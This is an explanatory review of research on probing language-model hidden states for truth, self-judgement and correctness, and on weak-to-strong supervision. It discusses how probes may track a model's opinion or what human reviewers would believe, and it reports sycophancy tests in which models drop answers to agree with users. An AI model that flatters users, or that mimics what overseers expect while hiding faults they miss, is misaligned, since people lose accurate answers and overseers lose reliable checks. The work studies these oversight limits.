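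The experiment used mathematics problems and film questions that ask for an actor's name. Four instruction-tuned models answered each question eight times. Lu kept the questions that a model had answered both correctly and incorrectly, picked one answer of each kind at random, and asked the model about each, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" Lu then kept only the pairs for which both responses were fairly confident, with a probability of "Yes" of at most 0.3 or at least 0.7. This left between 249 and 2,146 conflict cases, depending on the model and subject. Lu took the hidden states from the last token of the answer, which comes before the question about belief.

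Lu then fitted the directions on one subject and tested them on conflict cases from the other. The table shows AUCs averaged over the middle and later layers. A high AUC means that endorsed answers score above rejected ones on the self-judgement direction, or that correct answers score above wrong ones on the correctness direction.

| Model | Fitted on | Tested on | Self-judgement direction | Correctness direction |
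|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | Films | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films | Mathematics | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | Films | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films | Mathematics | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Mathematics | Films | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films | Mathematics | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Mathematics | Films | 0.928 | 0.167 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films | Mathematics | 0.776 | 0.441 |

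The self-judgement direction works in all eight transfers, while the correctness direction does worse than guessing in every one. Every conflict case is either correct but rejected by the model or wrong but endorsed by it. An AUC of 0.167 for correctness is therefore also an AUC of 0.833 for self-judgement, which means the correctness direction was tracking the model's judgement.

Most researchers have no self-judgement labels and subtract the average representation of wrong answers from that of correct ones. Lu also tested this method, and in all eight transfers the resulting direction ranked wrong but endorsed answers above correct but rejected ones, with AUCs between 0.567 and 0.874. Adjusting for the answers' probability and length did not remove the gap between the self-judgement and correctness directions. The same pattern appeared when Lu applied the directions to multiple-choice questions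 from MMLU and TruthfulQA.

Even on new questions from the subject it was fitted on, the correctness direction beat guessing only for Llama on mathematics. The hidden states may still contain information about correctness. In the example with two numbers, the first number identifies every correct answer, but the correctness direction is (2, 2), which gives B a score of −2 and C a score of 2. The direction fails because correctness and self-judgement both affect the second number. A classifier trained on enough conflict cases could learn to ignore that number, but Lu compared average hidden states and did not train such classifiers.

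The sample also contains only confident judgements, on questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time, so it does not show how often conflicts arise in ordinary use. All the models had at most 14 billion parameters and had received instruction training, and none of the questions involved code.

If a probe only follows the model's opinion, people could get the same information by asking the model, and that information would not be latent knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranked factual answers better than the models' own yes–no judgements did, so it probably detected something more than opinion. It might instead have measured the same opinion more precisely than a single question can. Testing the probe on conflict cases would help to decide between these explanations.

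### Predicting one model's success from another's hidden states

A probe may also respond to the question instead of the answer, by detecting questions that are easy for nearly every model. When Ashuach and colleagues compared a model's own hidden states with another model's, the model's own states had a consistent advantage only on factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

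The advantage on factual questions is smaller than the reported figure of about 5 per cent may suggest. That figure is a share of the distance that remained to a perfect score:

share = (AUC from own states − best AUC from another model) / (1 − best AUC from another model)

In a version of the experiment that added a 32-billion-parameter model, the differences in AUC for the three original models were between 0.015 and 0.034, averaged over all the layers tested. At the best layer, the difference reached 0.081.

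The advantage was close to zero in the early layers, appeared around layers 10 to 15 and grew from there. Ashuach and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is retrieving facts from its own memory, since earlier work places fact retrieval in the middle layers. In mathematics, no layer showed a consistent advantage. On one of the two mathematics datasets, other models' hidden states were better predictors at most layers.

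Part of the factual advantage may come from the way the test works. Suppose a probe reads Llama's hidden states to predict whether Gemma will answer correctly. During training, signs that Llama knows the answer are useful, because the two models usually succeed on the same questions. On questions where the models differ, those signs lead the probe to the wrong prediction and lower its score. The result is still evidence that hidden states contain information specific to each model, since otherwise Llama's states would not mislead the probe. But it may exaggerate how much a model's own states add.

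Much of the signal that probes pick up on factual questions seems to concern the question's subject. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced questions to their names and nouns, probes could still predict much of the models' success. A probe can learn that a model does well on questions about a certain actor without detecting anything about the answer the model will give.

### Recalling something false

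Models sometimes give wrong answers about subjects they know well. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama was born in Honolulu, but his name often appears near "Chicago" in the training text. The same association would help the model say where he lived before becoming president. A model that completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland" may know nothing about her and be guessing.

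Cheang and colleagues separated these kinds of error by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to later tokens and measuring how much the model's output probabilities changed. They called a wrong answer "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Out of 12,293 prompts, Llama 3 8B answered 3,506 correctly and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

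They then tested how well various scores distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives AUCs.

| Score | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
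| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

All the scores, including popularity (the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page), detect unassociated errors well. For associated errors, probability and popularity are no better than guessing, and the probes are only somewhat better. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, whether or not it is true.

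About 84 per cent of Llama's errors were unassociated, so a probe that only detects recall would have a high AUC on an ordinary mixture of errors. It would do worse on well-known subjects, because nearly 30 per cent of errors about the most popular subjects were associated, compared with about 1 per cent for the least popular.

Even the 0.69 for associated errors may be too high. By definition, these errors depend on the subject's name more than the average correct answer does, and a probe could detect this difference instead of the error. On the other hand, Cheang and colleagues studied only short factual completions from two fairly small models, and they did not ask the models to judge their own answers.

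They also trained Llama to decline to answer when it would be wrong. After training on unassociated errors, it declined on 82 per cent of new prompts of that kind. For associated errors, the equivalent figure was only 33 per cent. So the model itself did not easily learn a general difference between associated errors and correct answers.

Faulty programs could cause the same difficulty. If a task is a small variation on a well-known exercise, a model may write the standard solution to the original exercise. The program would look familiar and professional but be wrong, and a probe that detects recall would score it highly.

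### Familiar wording

If hidden states separate true statements from false ones partly because the text is familiar, unusual wording should make the two harder to separate. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* with ten models and four datasets. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated statements into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which reverses their truth value.

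They measured how unexpected each version was to the model using perplexity:

perplexity = e^−(average log-probability of the tokens)

Researchers use average log-probability to rank programs by likelihood, and text with a lower average log-probability has a higher perplexity.

In most tests of transfer, researchers train a probe on one kind of text and apply it to another. A failure may then mean only that the probe learned the wrong direction. Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered version, so a low AUC suggests that the hidden states themselves separate true from false less clearly.

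Probes on Llama 3.1 8B initially had AUCs of at least 0.96 for simple statements, but these fell as the wording became less familiar. The AUCs also fell on the other three datasets, and by about as much on questions the model had answered correctly in their original form. Asking the model whether a statement was true became unreliable even faster than probing did. The decline was steepest for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model tested, and very small for Gemma 3 4B.

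When Haller and colleagues trained a small neural network as the probe on negated statements, negation did not reduce the probe's performance. This suggests that the hidden states did contain the information, and that the failure Herrmann and Levinstein found came from what the earlier probes had learned.

The decline doesn't prove that the models' knowledge depends on familiar wording. A typo in a name can remove information a careful reader would need, and a clumsy translation can change a statement's meaning. Translation also lowered the AUCs without raising perplexity, so unfamiliarity, at least as measured by perplexity, can't fully explain the decline. But a programmer who relies on a probe should be cautious about low scores for code in an unusual style, since they might reflect the style rather than an error.

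### One truth direction or many?

Probes would be much more useful if every kind of correctness shared one direction, because researchers could find it on easy questions and apply it to hard ones. Marks and Tegmark gave reason to hope for this in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), arguing that models represent the truth of simple factual statements along a line and that probes could carry over to new topics. Their probes transferred imperfectly, though training on statements together with their negations helped.

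Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached a much less hopeful conclusion. They had models answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, then trained a probe on each dataset to predict which answers were right. Probes transferred fairly well between three datasets that require recalling facts. The biology and mathematics probes were mostly useful only within their own subject.

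To compare the probes, they used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles:

similarity = (w₁·w₂) / (|w₁| × |w₂|)

For most pairs it was below 0.5. Probes trained on six of the datasets together also did clearly worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. No weighted sum of the six separate directions could match that probe either.

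The original version of the paper by Armstrong and colleagues reported a similar result for three multiple-choice benchmarks. In two small models, the directions for school science, biology and common misconceptions were nearly at right angles, with cosine similarities between −0.15 and 0.15. The school science direction transferred to several academic subjects but not to misconceptions.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that both sides are partly right. They think hidden states contain some directions that separate true statements from false ones across many kinds of truth, some that do so for a few kinds and some for only one. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on statements whose truth depends on definitions, observation, logic, a fictional world or ethics. Probes trained on any one of these five kinds worked well on the others.

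They also object to ordinary cosine similarity, because it gives equal weight to parts of the hidden state that hardly vary. Their alternative includes the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the numbers in the hidden states vary, separately and together:

adjusted similarity = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Suppose the first number in each hidden state has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 0.01, and they vary independently. The directions (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary similarity of −24/26, or about −0.92, so they look almost opposite. But the second number barely varies between items, so both directions rank items almost entirely by the first. Their adjusted similarity is 99.75/100.25, or about 0.995.

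Low cosine similarity is therefore weak evidence that two probes detect different things. Ying and colleagues found that adjusted similarity accounts for 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transfer, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary measure. The high figure is partly to be expected, because the adjusted measure equals the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data. One of those probes was trained for that kind of data and makes few mistakes on it, so a probe whose scores closely match will also get most answers right.

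Ying and colleagues also trained a single probe on all their datasets, and it worked well on each one. They take this as evidence of a general truth direction. A simpler possibility is that the probe adds several task-specific directions together. If three tasks each use a separate number in the hidden state, the direction (1, 1, 1) can work for all three even though the model has no shared representation. Azizian and colleagues found that adding up the weights of separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven datasets, which fits this explanation. Ying and colleagues also mention this explanation as a possible reading of their general directions.

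The two studies also tested different tasks. Most of Ying and colleagues' statements were short and not written by the model, while Azizian and colleagues tested whether a model's own answer was right, which may require the model to check a calculation. Judging programs is closer to the second task, and directions fitted on one set of programs often transferred poorly to another. Neither study shows that a probe will work on a kind of problem missing from its training data. Ying and colleagues recommend training on the most varied data possible, but warn that new kinds of deception may still escape detection.

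### What a human would believe

The hardest alternative to rule out is that a probe detects what people would believe, like the "human simulator" that Christiano, Cotra and Xu described. If the hidden states represent both whether a program works and whether a reviewer would approve it, a probe trained on programs that reviewers judge accurately could learn to detect either one. The two differ only when reviewers are mistaken, and a reliable probe would be most valuable in those cases.

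Lu's design could help if there is another way to find the truth. Researchers could ask programmers to review code without running it, then run extensive tests. The conflict cases would be working programs that the reviewers rejected and faulty ones that they approved. A probe that ranked the working programs higher would be detecting something other than the reviewers' opinion. But if neither reviewers nor tests can find a fault, nobody could tell which programs are conflict cases. In this worst case, a probe that detects human belief could pass every available check and still fail when people rely on it.

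Two of Ying and colleagues' tests set truth against a user's wishes or opinions. In the first, a user who claimed expertise and had already chosen an answer asked the model science questions. The probes had to detect when the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the user. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had AUCs of only about 0.55. In a separate comparison without the ethical statements, probes reached 0.74 on pretrained Llama 70B and 0.62 on the version trained to chat. Chat training may therefore make this behaviour harder to detect with a probe for ordinary truth.

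In the second test, a user asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so only false statements did what the user wanted. Ying and colleagues counted the true statements as lies. A probe that detected literal truth would have ranked nearly all the statements the wrong way round, giving an AUC near 0, while one that detected what the user expected would have had an AUC near 1. The actual AUC was again about 0.55, so the probes did not clearly follow either property under this prompt.

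These results show that a probe can be almost perfect on plain statements but unreliable when someone's expectations conflict with the truth. This is not enough to conclude that probes usually detect human belief.

### When does a representation count as a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein address this difficulty by requiring accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each requirement excludes some alternatives that the others allow.

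They require accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. They considered requiring only that its beliefs be reasonable given its training, but that is much harder to test. The accuracy requirement applies only to subjects where people know the truth and can expect the model to know it too, so it cannot rule out a representation of what people believe.

A coherent representation of truth should be consistent across negations, rewordings and combined claims, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test this without knowing whether the claims are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent representation should not mark both "even" and "odd" as true. However, many properties besides truth are just as coherent, which was the problem with contrast-consistent search.

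Uniformity also requires that the same method of reading the representation work across domains. If a direction meant "true" for geography and "false" for arithmetic, Herrmann and Levinstein would count that as two methods.

Azizian and colleagues' results count against uniformity, at least for a model's own answers, while Ying and colleagues' five kinds of statement provide some support for it. The results on typos and translation suggest that coherence is limited. Lu's directions fail the accuracy requirement on conflict cases, but the model is wrong about those answers, so a probe that read the model's beliefs perfectly would fail there too.

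Smolin and Wilder infer beliefs from behaviour instead. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside models partly because they think behaviour provides too little evidence. A model cannot collect its winnings from a bet, for example, and may not care about money. Smolin and Wilder got around this by describing bets, the costs of different mistakes and other decision rules in their prompts. For each yes–no decision, their model is:

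log-odds of choosing "yes" = a + b × log-odds of z

The number z is the inferred degree of belief and is the same for every question about a case, while a and b are specific to each question. The value of a will differ between a question that requires near certainty for a "yes" and one that requires only a slight suspicion.

They inferred z from some answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of responses correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Using two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. They also checked whether knowing the true outcome helped predict an answer once z was known. For capable models it usually added little, so z already contained nearly all the information about the truth that affected the answers.

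On this approach, a model could store the same judgement in several ways and still have a belief, as long as it behaved consistently. The failure of probes to transfer would then make its hidden states harder to interpret, but it wouldn't be a reason to deny that the model has beliefs.

Behaviour alone does not solve the problem of the human simulator, though. The answers could be just as consistent if z were the model's estimate of what an expert would say, rather than of what is correct. Smolin and Wilder's cases could help to separate these possibilities, because medical tests, the rules of Werewolf and experimental data settle the outcomes whatever experts expect. Researchers could collect expert forecasts for the same cases and examine those where the experts were wrong. If z matched the outcomes of those cases more closely than it matched the forecasts, it would be hard to explain as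 an imitation of expert opinion.

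## Does the model itself use the information a probe finds?

Models use some of the information a probe finds. Changing certain hidden states can change whether a model accepts its own answer, so later layers must use something in those states. There is much less evidence that a model uses a correctness direction while it writes code, which matters to anyone hoping to improve that code by altering hidden states.

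### Information that nothing uses

Each layer adds its result to the hidden state it received, so information can travel through a model without affecting the output. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They had OLMo 3 32B process nine numbered sentences and added a vector to the hidden states of one of them. They then tested whether a linear probe on the last token's hidden state could identify the altered sentence.

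The probe was right 37.2 per cent of the time even when the model was untrained and its parameters were random. With shuffled labels it was right 11.3 per cent of the time, which is about chance. A probe can therefore recover information that the network has not learned to use. The added vector was four times as long as a typical hidden state, so a fault in a program would produce a much weaker signal.

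### Adding, removing and swapping

To test whether a model uses a direction v of length 1, researchers can add it to a hidden state or remove it:

adding: h′ = h + αv

removing: h′ = h − (v·h)v

If adding a correctness direction to a model's hidden states makes it write more working programs, and adding a random vector of the same length does not, then later layers respond to the direction. But they may not do so in ordinary use, because adding a large vector can create hidden states that never occur naturally. If adding the direction has no effect, the model may not use it, or the researchers may have picked the wrong layer or strength.

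Removal sets the score along v to zero. If v is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (2, 1), then v·h is 2 and the new state is (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0. If performance drops more than it does after removing a random direction, the model relies on something along v, which may not be a judgement of correctness. Removing a direction that the model needs to write any code at all would also lower performance. If performance does not drop, the model may not use the direction, or it may have the same information elsewhere.

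Researchers can also copy a hidden state from a run on the correct `add_up` program into a run on the faulty one, and let the later layers continue. If the model then accepts the faulty program, something in the copied state must have determined the verdict. But a copied state contains far more information than the probe reads, so this test gives less evidence about any particular direction.

### Working out what a program returns

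One way to judge the faulty `add_up` is to work out that it returns 7 for the list [3, 4, 5, 7]. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, studied how such an answer develops across the layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They used 24,300 short Python programs, each with a single digit as its result, and took two measurements at every layer:

- **Availability:** a linear probe picks the correct digit from the hidden state at the end of the prompt.
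- **Readiness:** the researchers copy that hidden state into a prompt that contains the question but not the code, and the model's own remaining layers pick the correct digit. They first subtract the scores that this prompt produces without the copied state.

An answer counts as ready at the first layer where both methods give the correct digit. Chen and colleagues call the gap between the probe's first success and this layer "brewing". On average, it lasted 10.7 layers, or about 38 per cent of the model's depth. Across 16 models, it ranged from 24 to 42 per cent of depth.

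The length of the gap depends on the definitions. Readiness requires the probe to also be correct, so it can never come before availability. Because the probe is tested at every layer, it may pick the right digit early by luck, although the main findings held when the researchers required success at two or three layers in a row. Later layers may also normally attend to the code, which the readiness test prevents.

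The model's final answer could go wrong at different stages:

| Outcome | Did the answer become ready? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | Yes | The model gave the correct answer |
| Overprocessed | Yes | Later layers changed it to a wrong answer |
| Misresolved | No | Late layers settled on a wrong digit |
| Unresolved | No | No digit stood out |

When the depth of function calls rose from one to three, the share of resolved cases fell from 61.1 to 2.5 per cent, and the share of unresolved cases rose from 19.1 to 57.4 per cent. The probe still found the answer at about the same layer. Increasing the number of arithmetic steps from two to four caused a different failure, raising the overprocessed share from 25.4 to 47.5 per cent.

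In overprocessed cases, Chen and colleagues then blended the hidden state from the layer where the answer became ready into a later layer, which restored the correct answer 47.8 per cent of the time. In unresolved cases, they moved the state from the layer where the probe first succeeded to one of the last few layers. This recovered between 22 and 38 per cent of the answers, depending on the type of program. The model's own layers could therefore use some of these states, but normally the answer was lost or never reached the output. The researchers needed to know the right answer to choose which state to move, so this is not yet a way to improve a model.

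This is good evidence that a probe can recover an answer before the model can use it. However, it concerns what a program returns, not whether that output is what the user asked for.

### Features that predict errors and features that change code

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for correctness directions in the pretrained version of Gemma 2 2B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They examined these features at the end of each prompt, before the model had written any code. To predict success or failure, they chose the features whose strength differed most between the two. To change the model's behaviour, they chose features that were often active before one outcome and seldom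 before the other.

The table compares the two predictive features with a rule that always makes the same prediction. Precision is the share of a feature's predictions that were right, recall is the share of relevant programs the feature found, and F1 combines them. The last column follows from the model's pass rate of 29.9 per cent.

| Feature predicts | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 if always predicted |
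|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.703 | 0.985 | 0.821 | 0.82 |
| Success | 0.362 | 0.828 | 0.504 | 0.46 |

Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the model represents errors as detectable anomalies but has no equivalent representation of correct code. The last column undermines this conclusion. About 70 per cent of the programs failed, so always predicting failure gives the same F1 as the error feature. Both features had an AUC of only about 0.6, and the asymmetry between them mostly reflects how often the model fails.

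Adding the feature chosen to promote correct code fixed 4.04 per cent of the failing programs, a statistically significant effect, but broke 14.66 per cent of the working ones. Without steering, the model would solve 299 of 1,000 tasks. Steering would fix about 28 failures and break about 44 successes, leaving 283 solved. Tahimic and Cheng therefore suggest steering only when an error seems likely, which would require a much better predictor than either of theirs.

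Removing the same feature had a far larger effect, breaking 83.6 per cent of the working programs, compared with 19.0 per cent for a control feature. But after the removal the model often wrote only comments or nothing at all, so it probably needs the feature to write any code, correct or not. Removing the feature chosen to represent incorrect code fixed 2.2 per cent of failures, less than the 5.5 per cent for the control.

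The model clearly uses one of these features, and the feature was present after pretraining alone. It is doubtful that the feature represents correctness.

### How a model catches its own mistakes

The causal evidence is stronger when a model judges an existing answer. Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, then showed it each answer and asked whether the answer was correct. The model accepted 98 per cent of its correct answers, but also 68 per cent of its incorrect ones.

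A probe on the line break after the answer predicted the model's verdict on that answer with an AUC of 0.986. The best baseline, which used the answer's probability, the model's earlier stated confidence and whether the answer was correct, reached 0.908. The line break comes before the instruction to check the answer, so the model had largely formed its verdict before it reached the request. The probe was predicting the model's verdict on its own answer, which Lu found can differ from whether the answer is correct.

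The researchers also tested whether surface features of the text could explain these results. A control using 100 word-frequency features from the question, 100 from the answer, and the length of each predicted the verdict with an AUC of only 0.564.

Predicting which of the changed wrong answers would become right was harder. For Gemma, the probe's AUC was 0.614, while the baseline built from the model's outputs did no better than guessing. The surface features reached 0.585 when predicting whether second answers were correct, so wording may account for a good part of Gemma's result, if the two figures cover the same cases. The probe did better for Qwen 2.5 7B, with an AUC of 0.774 compared with 0.568 for the output baseline.

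To test whether the model used the state at the line break, Kumaran and colleagues measured how well it told right answers from wrong ones:

d′ = z(share of correct answers accepted) − z(share of incorrect answers accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. If the model accepts right and wrong answers equally often, d′ is 0. On 1,000 questions, d′ was 1.17. The researchers replaced the input vectors for the answer's tokens with averages, which erased the specific answer and reduced d′ to 0.09. Restoring only the original layer-30 hidden state at the line break raised d′ to 0.89, recovering about 74 per cent of the loss.

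Probes could predict the verdict from the states at two later tokens, but restoring the state at either token had no effect at any layer. The model did not use the information the probes found there for its verdict.

By contrast, removing the line-break state by replacing it with an average made almost no difference. But at some layers, replacing both that state and the state at the answer's last token did more damage than replacing the last-token state alone. The model seems to store the judgement in both places, so removing only the line-break state would have wrongly suggested that it played no part.

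Later layers therefore use some information in the hidden state at the line break to detect errors. But the experiment restored the whole hidden state, which may include the answer as well as information about whether it is correct. Changing the state only along the probe's direction would test more specifically whether the model uses what the probe finds.

### Steering towards truth

The best-known early attempt to make a model act on such information is *Inference-Time Intervention* by Li, Patel and colleagues (2023). They trained probes on the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, to separate true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions. The best probe on LLaMA 7B was 83.3 per cent accurate, and the paper reported a gap of about 40 percentage points between what probes could classify and what the model generated. That comparison exaggerates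 the hidden knowledge, because a probe can judge a given answer correctly about half the time by guessing, while a model that has to write an answer has no such baseline.

They then shifted the outputs of the most accurate heads while the model wrote:

x′ = x + ασθ

Here θ is the direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it, and α sets the strength. The main score was the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, since a model could avoid every falsehood by replying "I have no comment". The score rose from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions.

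For the original pretrained LLaMA, the choice of direction made a large difference:

| Direction added | Truthful and informative (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5 |
| Random | 31.2 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 33.4 |
| Probe weights | 34.8 |
| Difference between true and false averages | 42.3 |

In a separate comparison where each method could use only 5 per cent of the questions, putting examples in the prompt scored 49.5 per cent and the intervention scored 43.5 per cent. An ordinary prompt could therefore bring out much of what the intervention did.

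A direction that is good for reading a hidden state may not be good for steering the model. Suppose a hidden state is (c + n, n), where c is 1 for true answers and −1 for false ones, and n is unrelated noise. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which recovers c exactly, so its direction is (1, −1). Steering along this direction changes both numbers by equal amounts, so if later layers use only the first number, half of the change has no effect. The difference between the average hidden states for true and false answers is (2, 0), so steering along it changes only the first number.

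Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested this in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, using three instruction-tuned models and a series of directions between these two types. They kept the side effects on unrelated text equal, so that no direction could seem more effective just because it disturbed the model more. For truthfulness and sentiment, steering worked best with directions closer to the difference between the averages in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. If steering with a probe's weights has no effect, that is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a usable representation.

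Some later studies did find specific effects on truthfulness. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), pushing Qwen2-7B opposite ways along a learned correctness direction changed its TruthfulQA accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, compared with −0.8 for a random direction. The study labelled answers as correct by matching keywords, which is a weak method. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) reports that directions learned on TruthfulQA also improved multiple-choice results on two other sets of factual questions, so the directions are not purely a product of that benchmark.

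Steering has been less successful at producing answers that a model does not already tend to give. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing or training an intervention, and none consistently changed the success rate on new questions, though the tests were small. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "unknown" on questions about obscure facts. This raised the share of refusals by 18 to 44 percentage points for wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, but by only 2 to 5 points for wrong answers that they gave consistently. It rarely produced a correct answer, even when one of the model's other attempts had been right.

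### What a model can report

If a model's hidden states show that a program is wrong, the simplest way to use that information would be for the model to report it. Rubin and colleagues found that a model can learn to report information long after a probe can decode it. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, their probe located the altered sentence 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. By the end of pretraining, the probe was right 99.1 per cent of the time and the model 89.6 per cent. A model's ability to report information also depends on where in the computation the information arises. When the researchers altered the sentence at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the fully trained model was right only 37.7 per cent of the time.

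*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, offers a possible explanation. For each word, the researchers found the direction in the model's internal representations that, averaged over many contexts, makes the model more likely to output that word now or later. They then split Claude Sonnet 4.5's representations of various concepts into a part built from these directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, but swapping it had a much larger effect on the model's answers. In these tests, the model had selected an item, such as a sport, without naming it. When the researchers replaced the first part with that of another item, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder.

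The method selects directions for their effect on output, so some advantage was inevitable. But the paper also shows that a model can use information that is not in this reportable form. Anthropic's summary of the paper, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes an experiment in which researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the reportable part while Claude processed a Spanish passage. Claude then said the language was French, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

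The summary also describes Claude reading code with a bug that nobody had pointed out. The word "ERROR" was active in the reportable part of its hidden states. This is close to the kind of knowledge Burns and colleagues had in mind, but a single example doesn't show how often the word appears for faulty programs or for working ones.

A correct report does not prove that a model has inspected its own states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for that claim. The report must depend on internal information that cannot be recovered from the input alone, and the model must represent something about its own representations, not just use them. In one type of study, models had learned to predict labels that researchers derived from the models' hidden states. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers, given only the input's word vectors, predicted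 these labels about as well as the models did.

They also re-examined experiments in which researchers inject a concept into a model's hidden states and ask whether it notices. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported the injection. But the models also reported one when the prompt had only told them to be obsessed with the concept, and they could not reliably distinguish the two cases when given a third option. The models may have detected something unusual without identifying it as a change to their hidden states.

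A model doesn't need introspection in this strict sense to judge code. It could tell a programmer whether a program is right by analysing the program, without representing its own states. Its internal information about correctness only has to affect its answer. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reviews evidence that training can help models report things they have learned implicitly, but a model trained on people's verdicts might still learn to report what people would conclude instead.

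One criterion in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) requires a model's report to change when researchers alter the internal property it describes. This criterion could help to show whether the model uses the information a probe finds. Researchers could keep the program's text fixed, change the hidden state along a correctness direction, and see whether the model's verdict changes to match. As with any probe, they would have to find that direction using faults that reviewers miss.

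## Does stored knowledge explain why strong models outdo their weak supervisors?

Stored knowledge is only part of the explanation. Weak labels can bring out information that a strong model's hidden states already contain, but how well this works also depends on whether the model can learn the supervisor's mistakes. When researchers made the mistakes very easy to copy, the strong model's advantage almost disappeared, even though its pretraining was the same.

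### Training on weak labels

Burns and colleagues went through four steps, with a small model in the place of a human supervisor:

1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on half of the data, using the true labels. Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a particular task.
2. This weak supervisor labelled the other half of the data.
3. They fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the student, on the weak labels.
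4. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on true labels. Its accuracy serves as a ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do with perfect supervision.

Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor is right on 60 per cent of test items, the student on 70 and the ceiling model on 85. The student has gained 10 of a possible 25 points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 40 per cent. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of 0.

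The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. On 22 language-classification datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40 per cent when supervisor and student were similar in size. On reward modelling, the task of predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the PGR was roughly 10 per cent and almost never above 20.

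A positive PGR shows that the student beat its supervisor, but not that the weak labels improved the student. *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the student should also have to beat the same strong model without weak training. Burns and colleagues made this comparison in some of their experiments. On chess, students with much weaker supervisors sometimes did worse than the same model without weak training. On seven language tasks, the largest models did about as well when prompted with five correctly labelled examples as after plain weak training. An ordinary prompt could therefore bring out much of what these models knew.

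### The confidence loss

To discourage the student from copying the supervisor's mistakes, Burns and colleagues added an extra term, the confidence loss, which changes the target that the student trains towards:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

The weight α on the student's own answer starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the supervisor's label gives a statement a 0.4 probability of being true and the student gives it 0.8. Training on the weak label alone would pull the student towards 0.4. With α at 0.75 and the student's answer rounded up to 1, the target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85, so training slightly raises the student's probability instead.

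With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. The students also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. The extra term contains almost no new information about the task, so the improvement must come from the student. (It does use the fact that half of the statements are true, because the researchers set the rounding threshold to split each batch in half. For most models and datasets this made little difference.)

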